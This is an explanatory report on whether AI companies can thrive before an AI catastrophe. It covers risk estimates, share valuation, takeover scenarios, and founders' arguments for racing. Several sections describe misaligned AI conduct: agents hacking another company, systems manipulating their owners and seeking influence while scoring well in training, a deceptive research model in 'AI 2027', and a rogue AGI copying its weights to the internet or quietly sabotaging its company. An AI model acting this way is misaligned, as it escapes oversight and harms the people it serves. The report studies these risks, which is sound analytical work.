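# Whether companies can thrive before an AI catastrophe, and what investors can infer

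## What does it mean for a company to thrive before an AI catastrophe?

In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and would co-found the AI company OpenAI within months, told Airbnb's Open Air conference that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "great companies" would appear in the meantime. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported the remark the same day. Both forecasts now matter in practice, because OpenAI and its rival Anthropic earn billions of dollars from AI while some of the people who build it warn that it could kill everyone. Finance and economic history, as much as computer science, can help investors judge whether they can consistently believe both forecasts and whether they can infer anything about the first from the second.

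Accounts of the wording differ a little. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a longer version, in which AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world and the great companies are ones "created with serious machine learning", meaning software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. TechRadar treats the line as a joke, and Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, called it "at least partially in jest". Altman's tone was probably light, but in the same interview he said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, took these statements seriously. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with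 extreme risks from technology, he noted that the sum was about ten thousand times the institute's own grant programme.

Altman also explained the worry at length in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, an essay from the same year. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a system would not need to hate people to wipe them out. It might do so in pursuit of some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. The essay confirms that he was worried, but it contains no estimate that the world will "probably" end. It also doesn't specify how long the "meantime" might last, because Altman found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether machine intelligence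 was ten years away or a hundred.

The line resurfaced in 2026 because events seemed to match it. In June, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, the two companies called for a global slowdown in the development of the most capable AI, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public, all within a fortnight. By August the quotation was appearing so often that Linternaute's *L'IA mènera probablement à la fin du monde* (2026) explained it to French readers as both a warning and a hope. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* objects that people usually share the line without the part about companies, even though that is the part that has come true. In September OpenAI postponed its flotation until 2027, while Anthropic went ahead with plans for its own but had not yet listed when Katz (2026),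 in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reported Altman's doubts in November.

Altman no longer talks as he did in 2015. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that in August 2026 he complained that AI developers had spent years discussing extinction and job losses without explaining what the technology was good for. The Business Times' *‘Ill-advised moment’: OpenAI’s Altman rules out 2026 IPO amid AI safety fears* (2026) quotes an interview from a month later in which he called a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable". According to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026), he added that he did not know how anyone could arrive at such a number.

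### What counts as a catastrophe, and how likely researchers think it is

This report uses the term *AI catastrophe* because "the end of the world" is too vague to reason about. An AI catastrophe is an outcome of advanced AI that kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Human extinction is the extreme case. The *AI transition* is the period in which AI goes from a tool to a technology that can do most human work. The *intermediate period*, Altman's "meantime", is the time between an AI company's first large commercial success and the outcome of the transition, good or bad. For OpenAI, this period might begin with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and nobody knows when it will end.

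Researchers who expect a catastrophe mostly fear that humans will lose control of AI. Companies and governments are handing more and more decisions to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and an agent can take dangerous or illegal steps towards a goal that a human set without meaning harm. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A more capable agent could do more harm in the same way. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

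Some forecasters doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe because they expect early, smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before the toll becomes enormous. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that speculative scenarios draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They also object to how surveys frame the question.

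Estimates of the risk vary with how catastrophe is defined. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of all people within a five-year period (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In its latest round, in December 2024, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied.

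Some people inside the AI companies give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act on human values), who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The estimates therefore range from 2% to 70%, though the lowest and highest concern different outcomes, dates and conditions. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. An investor can use all these figures only as judgements,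 because there are no past cases to count.

### Three claims in one remark

Readers could draw three claims from Altman's sentence, each needing quite different support. The most modest is that commercial success and a later catastrophe are compatible. This requires only that the period before the catastrophe be long enough for someone to build a business, and that customers pay during it. The claim is hard to deny unless one thinks that the first AI able to earn substantial revenue would also cause the catastrophe, and the years since ChatGPT are evidence against that.

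A stronger claim is that companies are *likely* to succeed on the way to catastrophe. Altman's longer wording leans in this direction, since the great companies are built on the same technology that brings the end. The argument would be roughly that only very capable systems could cause a catastrophe, that such systems cost enormous sums to develop, and that companies raise those sums most easily when they already sell something useful. Each step could fail. A government might build the dangerous system in secret and sell nothing, or abilities might improve so fast that the catastrophe happens before companies find customers.

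Investors would most like to know whether a thriving AI company should change anyone's estimate of the danger. Altman said nothing about this, but listeners draw opposite conclusions. Some take booming sales as a sign that the products are safe enough to use, while others take them as a sign that dangerous systems are close. The claim that great companies are likely to appear before a catastrophe does not settle the matter, because their success is evidence only if it is more likely in one outcome than in the other. Suppose that great AI companies appear in nine out of ten possible futures that end in catastrophe. If they also appear in nine out of ten futures that end well, their appearance does not change the odds of catastrophe.

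There may well be such a difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the experts' estimate is five times as high if progress is rapid, which is presumably also when AI companies have the most to sell. But an investor who already knows how fast AI is progressing may learn little more from the companies' sales.

### Revenue, profit, valuation and return

"Great" also needs defining, since a company can be great by one measure and poor by another. *Revenue* is what customers pay the company in a year, and *profit* is what remains after costs. The *valuation* is the market value of the whole company, which is the share price times the number of shares. The *return to shareholders* is what they gain or lose on the money they put in, counting both the change in share price and any cash the company paid them.

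Suppose an AI company has 1 billion shares at $100 each, which values it at $100 billion. It takes in $5 billion a year and spends $10 billion. Over five years, its annual revenue grows to $50 billion and its annual costs to $70 billion, so its annual loss widens from $5 billion to $20 billion. To pay for the losses and for new data centres, the company sells another billion shares. At the end of the five years, the market values it at $150 billion, or $75 for each of its 2 billion shares. Its revenue has grown tenfold and its valuation has risen by half, but it has never made a profit, and someone who bought a share at the start has lost a quarter of their money.

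Real companies show the same gaps. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* puts OpenAI's planned 2026 spending on computing at $50 billion, against revenue of roughly $25 billion. These are trade-press figures, and revenue may turn out higher, but it would have to double to cover computing alone. An investor's return also depends on when they buy. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public in 2026, and its shares surged until the company was valued at $1.8 trillion, but Prothom Alo reports that they were tumbling by June. Anyone who bought at the peak had a loss, even though SpaceX was one of the most valuable companies in the world.

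### Why a share has a price, and who bears the loss

A share is worth something because it entitles its owner to part of the cash that the company will hand over in future, mostly as *dividends*, which are regular payments out of profit. Money that arrives later is worth less today, partly because the owner could have invested it in the meantime and partly because it may not arrive. The yearly rate at which investors mark it down is the *discount rate*. At 8%, a payment of $100 due in one year is worth 100/1.08, or $92.59, and the same payment due in ten years is worth 100/1.08¹⁰, or $46.32. The price of a share is the sum of all the expected payments D, each marked down in this way at the discount rate r:

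Price = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If the payment is the same every year, the sum is D/r, so a share that pays $5 a year forever is worth 5/0.08, or $62.50. If the payments grow at a steady rate g, lower than r, the sum is D₁/(r − g). A share whose first payment is $5 and whose payments grow 5% a year is worth 5/(0.08 − 0.05), or about $167.

The growing share depends more on later payments than the steady share does. The first ten years of payments supply about 54% of the steady share's price but only about 25% of the growing share's. If everyone knew that a catastrophe would stop all payments after year ten, the steady share would fall from $62.50 to about $34, and the growing share from $167 to about $41. AI companies are mostly of the growing kind, so an early end would reduce their value the most. If the date is unknown and there is only some chance of catastrophe each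 year, the price falls much as it would with a higher discount rate.

Many young companies pay no dividends. Their shareholders count on payments in the distant future, or on selling to someone who does. An individual shareholder can therefore do very well before the catastrophe by selling in time, without ever receiving any of the company's profits. Shareholders as a group can't do this, because every share sold has a buyer, and someone will still hold it when the catastrophe comes.

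As owners, those last holders lose only what they paid for their shares. Under *limited liability*, people with a claim against a company can take its assets but not its shareholders' houses or savings. Courts make rare exceptions, mainly for fraud. Suppose that a company with assets of $200 billion and no other debts causes $1 trillion of damage. It goes bankrupt, and its victims divide the $200 billion. The victims, their insurers or taxpayers bear the other $800 billion. A shareholder who paid $100 loses $100, the same as if the company had gone bankrupt for lack of customers.

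An AI catastrophe would make this gap as wide as possible. It might kill people who never owned a share as well as the shareholders, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue the company or hear the case. The share price cannot fall below zero, however many people the catastrophe kills.

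## How could AI companies prosper until a catastrophe?

AI researchers have published several scenarios in which a catastrophe follows years of good business. They wrote these scenarios to show how people might lose control of AI, not to forecast earnings. But each scenario includes paying customers, so readers can work out why profits rise and whether the owners would have noticed anything wrong in the accounts.

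### Profits that stop measuring what people want

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a scenario in which AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. For example, an AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the results come in quickly. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder to learn, because nobody can easily check whether the help was good. In the scenario, customers buy AI services that deliver measurable results, and companies use the same technology to raise their profits, which are also easy to measure. At first a company can earn more by serving its customers better, but Christiano argues that higher profits eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

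Companies' accounts could look excellent throughout and still be accurate, because auditors check whether a company received the money it reports, not whether its customers are better off. In Christiano's scenario, shareholders would "own" (his quotation marks) increasingly profitable companies, but if they tried to use their profits to change the world, advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. He expects people to get richer for a while, and intellectuals to be unsure whether things are going well or badly.

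Owners who did notice could not easily take work back from AI. Christiano told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that handing work to AI is like hiring 100 billion employees. Almost everybody "doing anything in the world" would then be an AI system, he said, and those systems would not want people to reverse the change.

Christiano calls this ending a whimper, and he also describes a sudden one, which he calls a bang. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence will also try to score well, because developers deploy the systems that do. Such systems would make money for their owners and look harmless until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a cyberattack might then set off the collapse. Owners might see a few early signs, such as an automated company that disappears with the money, but companies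 that promptly fix small failures may never get a medium-sized warning. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He takes some comfort in the gradual way training changes systems, because they may learn to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to pursue influence.

### Companies that trade mostly with one another

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks people could lose control without any single company or system being to blame. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that studies a company's cash flow and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Other companies must buy it or fall behind. It replaces managers, then engineers and finally almost everyone. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with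 one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web". They also sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. Roughly speaking, their software has learned to maximise production, but nobody can read its exact goals. Eventually the web uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

In one version of the story, the companies find banks too slow and pay each other in digital currencies, so auditors learn little. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, until the stricter countries relax their rules. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or placating them. While business was booming, an owner's best warning would be that nobody understood what the company was buying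 and selling anymore.

Critch also describes a version that takes months, in which a fictional company called CoinMart releases bargaining software. Developers use it to build organisations that run themselves and take a cut of the deals they arrange. By day 150 these organisations do business with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. In the second year they start to cover the Earth's surface with factories, so human shareholders get little more than a year of gains.

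Competition explains why every company in these stories automates, but not why the companies end up acting against their owners. A fully automated company that did what its shareholders wanted could join the production web and keep its costs just as low. The catastrophe also requires the companies' goals to differ from their owners'. Critch explains this difference by assuming that the software learned its goals from early business results and that people cannot inspect them. Someone who expects researchers to solve that problem has less reason to fear the production web.

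### An economy that needs fewer workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. They point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies serve people because people have money, which they earn mainly by doing work that companies need. Once AI can do that work better or more cheaply, companies buy AI labour instead, and those that insist on human oversight fall behind. People then suffer *displacement*, the loss of income when AI does their work and others own the AI.

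Profits could rise enormously before a catastrophe. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. If AI doubles output to $200 and the workers' share falls to 10%, workers' income drops to $20 while owners' income rises to $180. Even wages may give no early warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

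In the milder outcome, people keep their wealth, through shares or government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Shareholders would probably be safe for longer than workers, but only while governments protected human property. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. An attentive shareholder might see part of this in a company's accounts, because less of its revenue would come from households and more from automated companies. But a harmless boom in trade between businesses could produce the same figures.

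*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology keeps progressing while people gradually lose power. Progress might stall if impoverished customers stopped buying or angry voters closed data centres. Profits would then fall, and the slide towards catastrophe would probably slow too.

### A boom led by one company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates and dollar figures, which the scenarios so far almost entirely lack. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, sells AI agents that work like employees. In 2026 OpenBrain takes in $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing, while the stock market rises by 30%. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than its typical employee, and investors put billions into start-ups that build on such models. In October 2027, according to a panel beside the story,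 OpenBrain has revenue of $191 billion a year and a valuation of about $8 trillion, or 42 times revenue.

OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself and uses them to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which does this research better than any human but is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

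In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's revenue comes from models weaker than Agent-4, so shareholders would learn little about Agent-4 from it. They might notice how much computing the company devotes to research. But even the safety team, with full access to Agent-4's predecessor, can't tell whether that system has become more honest or better at lying. Shareholders' gains also depend on the government. American officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain and draw up plans to give it data centres taken from its rivals, whose shareholders could lose heavily before any catastrophe.

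The story is one detailed possibility among many. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to make it as plausible as they could at that level of detail, and that each added detail makes a story less likely to be true. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their middle estimates were somewhat later. The revenue figure looks reasonable so far. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put OpenAI's *run rate* near $50 billion at the end of September 2026. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so when revenue is growing fast it exceeds what the company actually takes in over the calendar year. OpenAI's total for 2026 may therefore be not far from OpenBrain's $35 billion.

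### When companies do not prosper first

A company might make a dangerous system before it had much to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of AI catastrophe, thinks that AI could jump from modest usefulness to overwhelming ability very quickly. Regulation could reduce sales further by keeping useful AI off the market until the jump. Christiano accepts that faster progress makes his own scenario less likely, because it requires time for AI to spread through the economy. He writes that in a very fast transition, the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory. The laboratory would then have large research costs and little revenue, much like a failing company.

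A serious accident could also end the boom early. If an AI system killed thousands of people, governments might ban the most capable models, and the companies would lose their best products. The accidents of 2026 did not lead to a ban, and a ban might not last. Christiano and Critch both expect countries that restrict AI to fall behind those that do not, so a country with a ban would be under pressure to lift it. A ban could ruin today's shareholders and only postpone the catastrophe, particularly if some government continued the work in secret.

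A financial crash would hurt shareholders in a different way. AI companies spend money long before they earn it, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion by 2030. FutureSearch expects OpenAI to lose about $64 billion in 2026 under standard accounting rules, or $14 billion on the narrower measure that people usually cite. If investors stopped covering such losses, OpenAI would have to cut its spending sharply, and weaker companies would fail. A richer company or a government could then buy the failed companies' data centres and trained models cheaply and continue their work, so the catastrophe might still happen under different owners.

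Finally, AI might spread everywhere without making much money for the companies that build it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* roughly estimates what OpenAI could earn. World output is about $110 trillion a year, and perhaps 20% of it comes from work that people can do remotely. If AI made that work 10% more productive, the gain would be $2.2 trillion a year, and if OpenAI captured a tenth of the gain, its revenue would be $220 billion. But suppose that rivals with similar models forced prices down until OpenAI captured only 1%. Its revenue would then be $22 billion, less than half its run rate in September 2026, and customers would keep nearly all the rest of the gain. The danger would be no smaller, and cheap AI might even spread faster.

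### How the speed of the transition sets the length of the boom

Researchers use the word *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the debate over its speed to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would arrive gradually, like the Industrial Revolution. Christiano took the gradual side against Yudkowsky in 2021. He expects that before anyone builds AI able to transform the world, others will build and sell AI that is nearly as powerful, because it would be very profitable. In his version of a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. Yudkowsky thinks economic growth could look fairly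 ordinary until shortly before a catastrophe.

The disagreement matters to investors because a faster takeoff leaves companies less time to sell anything. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to *AI 2027*, METR found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Suppose that AI starts to sell well when it can do one-hour tasks, and could take over when it can do tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting from one to the other takes 11 doublings, which is nearly six and a half years at seven months each and less than four years at four months each. If AI sped up its own development until each doubling took a month, companies would have only 11 months, and many customers need longer than that to adopt new software. Both thresholds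 are guesses, but wherever they lie, halving the doubling time halves the time between them.

So far, revenue has grown roughly as Christiano's side would expect. According to Fortune, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion to over $20 billion during 2025. If FutureSearch's figure of $50 billion for September 2026 is right, revenue has kept growing at a little more than threefold a year. FutureSearch (2025) had predicted $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI passed the central forecast about nine months early, and FutureSearch now expects $95 billion by mid-2027.

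Christiano has proposed a way to score such evidence. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may not know how much AI will earn beforehand, and may think yearly revenue is equally likely to stop in any of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion. Reaching $100 billion takes four of those steps, so on this view revenue had only a one in three chance of getting that far. On the slow view, it was almost certain to. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should therefore put the chance of a fast takeoff at 25% once revenue reaches $100 billion. OpenAI alone was halfway there in late 2026, and the industry as a whole had probably passed it. Adding up company totals is unreliable, however, because companies count revenue differently. Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI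 counts only its own share of some such sales.

People who expect a fast takeoff can reject the scoring. Their theory is about a kind of AI that they believe nobody has built yet, and they can say that it predicts nothing about sales of today's products. This is fair, but then they can't cite modest revenue as evidence for their view either. Christiano's prediction is also still far from coming true. OpenAI's run rate is less than 0.05% of world output, and the world economy is growing by far less than 19% a year.

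Capabilities have grown faster than revenue. A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase each year. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. Seven more doublings from 16 hours would reach the working year in the example above in about the summer of 2028. If OpenAI's revenue kept its recent pace until then, it would be somewhat over $400 billion a year, still less than half a percent of world output. On these assumptions, the result falls between the two sides of the debate, because AI companies would grow very large, but AI could become dangerous before it had transformed the economy.

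### Would a dangerous system's value show in prices beforehand?

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, give a reason to think that investors would have some warning. They imagine a company, Alpha, that spends $1 trillion on training an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what a human mind can. The AGI, called Alice, then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha still has at least a hundred times Alice's resources, but it may be unable to contain her, because much of its value lies in her *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and she has a copy of them. Xu and Shulman compare her to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. That is only 0.01% of the fund's money, but an employee who knows its secret trading strategies may have taken closer to 10% of its value.

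Alice could sell her weights to a rival, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times her training cost, that competition halves the available profits, and that Beta wins 10% to 50% of the market. Multiplying these gives a value of $50 billion to $750 billion. Xu and Shulman put the top of the range at $1.5 trillion, apparently because they leave out the halving there, but the weights would be very valuable either way.

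They then argue that investors would have priced in this value in advance. They quote Christiano's reasoning that if someone can raise the money to train an AGI able to take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AGI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits for six months. Investors who understood this would compete for such opportunities, bidding up the price of computers and researchers until training a powerful model returned perhaps three times its cost rather than thirty. By the time an AGI could take over, the market for systems like it would already make up a moderate share of the world's wealth.

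The argument depends on investors seeing AGI coming and correctly predicting its value, so it applies better to slow takeoffs than to sudden jumps. The weights may also sell for less than the argument implies. Ben Pace replied to the post that two competitors can undercut each other until prices fall to the cost of production. Xu agreed that in theory prices should fall to the cost of serving one more customer, which is very low for software, but he could not find data on what happens in practice. An AI able to take over the world might therefore be cheap to buy.

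Other readers objected to measuring power by wealth at all. Donald Hobson argued that an AI could steal or sabotage resources it did not own, or take over with a discovery that needed only ordinary laboratory equipment. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, pointed to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, who conquered far larger societies with small forces. He added that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to work for the company or quietly undermine its plans. If Hobson and Kokotajlo are right, a system could be dangerous well before it is worth a large share of the world's wealth.

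Valuations in late 2026 were high, but not on the scale that Xu and Shulman describe. FutureSearch expects OpenAI to be worth about $1.34 trillion three months after its shares start trading, or roughly 1% of one year's world output. Either a system able to take over was still years away, or investors did not expect one, or such a system need not be worth that much. Even a much higher valuation would not show whether the system was safe, because Alpha would earn the same from an obedient Alice as from one waiting to escape.

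### The scenarios compared

The lengths of time below are rough, and several scenarios give no dates at all.

| Scenario | Do companies prosper first? | For how long? | Do owners keep the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits replace what people want (*What failure looks like*) | Yes | Probably years, or until a shock if the end is sudden | On paper, but they lose control of what their money does |
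| Production web (Critch) | Yes | Years, or little more than one year in the fast version | No |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Yes | Probably many years | For as long as governments protect human property |
| Race ending of *AI 2027* | Yes, the leading company most of all | Until 2030 | No |
| Sudden jump in capability | Hardly | Months at most | No |
| Accident followed by a ban | Yes, until the ban | Unknown | Only those who sell in time |
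| Financial crash | Revenue grows, but profits may never come | Until investors stop covering the losses | Only those who sell in time |
| Competition passes the gains to customers | Customers gain far more than companies do | Any length | They have little to keep |

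## How do founders and their backers justify the risk?

In most of these scenarios, the owners of AI companies eventually lose their gains, and in some they die. Several founders and backers of the leading companies believed that something like this could happen and went ahead anyway. They mostly argue that AI is coming whatever they do, so they can reduce the danger more from inside the industry than outside it.

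### If someone will build it anyway

Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should get there first. The email later became evidence in a lawsuit between the two men. A decade later, Altman reasoned in much the same way, saying that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and AI might slip away from the people who cared most about its effects on society (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*).

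Musk took a similar path. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In July he announced his own AI company, xAI. He said he would press pause if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build AI well. He wanted to make it "maximally curious", because he expected a curious AI to find the world more interesting with people in it. But curiosity would be weak protection for people, since scientists find mice interesting and still experiment on them.

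This argument depends on how much an extra competitor speeds everyone up. Suppose a careless company would build powerful AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one with a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But suppose its arrival makes both companies hurry, which adds six percentage points to each one's risk. The risks become 26% and 16%, which average 21%, so the careful company has made the world slightly more dangerous even though it is much safer than its rival. Nobody can measure these numbers, and would-be founders have a reason to underestimate the effect of haste.

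OpenAI's founders promised in their 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and the founders of AI companies rarely think their rivals are. So far, this distrust has led them to start more companies. Altman did not want to leave AI to Google. Dario Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*.

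### Setting an example from the front

OpenAI's founders also argued in its charter that the company had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He says Anthropic can publish safety techniques for others to use and compete on safety so that rivals have to match it, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

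Amodei's best example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A larger example came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

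Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to do the same, and that its safety standards are "woefully inadequate" even if everyone copies them. He also points to Amodei's remark that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could set an example from second place and speed up the field less. Amodei answers that the influence would be weaker, but he does not estimate by how much.

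A leading company can also influence the law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most capable models, in 2025, and Amodei now wants federal legislation that goes further. But a company that helps write the rules may shape them to suit itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic lobbied Congress in 2026 for a draft bill that would let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. After the draft leaked in October, Anthropic said it would revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Tech Trenches adds that a rich company can afford testing and delays more easily than a small one trying to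 catch up.

### Paying for safety research

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models because some dangers may appear only in large systems, and some safety techniques may work only on them. Such systems are expensive, and customers are an obvious source of money. Amodei returned to this point in November 2026, on the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In a statement quoted by the Hindustan Times, he said that the sale put the company in a stronger financial position and strengthened its "resolve to do the right thing". He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe.

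The weakness of this argument is that the same money also pays for more powerful AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in 2026 that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training, and probably less than $1 billion on safety research. The comparison is rough because the larger figure includes buildings and electricity, and Tallinn said it was hard to decide what counts as safety. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio is still 100 to 1. Revenue makes people safer only if safety research keeps up with the systems it is meant to control, and it could fall behind even if its budget grows every year.

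Companies can change the ratio of safety work to capabilities work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. In *Core Views*, Anthropic also considered that its safety research might fail. If making AI safe turned out to be impossible, it thought its job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world. Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe this. But as thezvi points out, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe AI is possible, or how he would find out he was wrong.

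### A rival state would not wait

Amodei considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. To slow US companies without letting China overtake them, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A larger lead would give US companies more time to spend on safety before a rival catches up.

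Building advanced AI first, however, helps only if the winner can control it, because an AI that nobody can control is about as dangerous in California as in Beijing. In thezvi's view, the US lead is also larger than Amodei acknowledges, so fear of China is a poor reason to hurry. He asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If Amodei would still refuse, China is not his main reason for continuing, and his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

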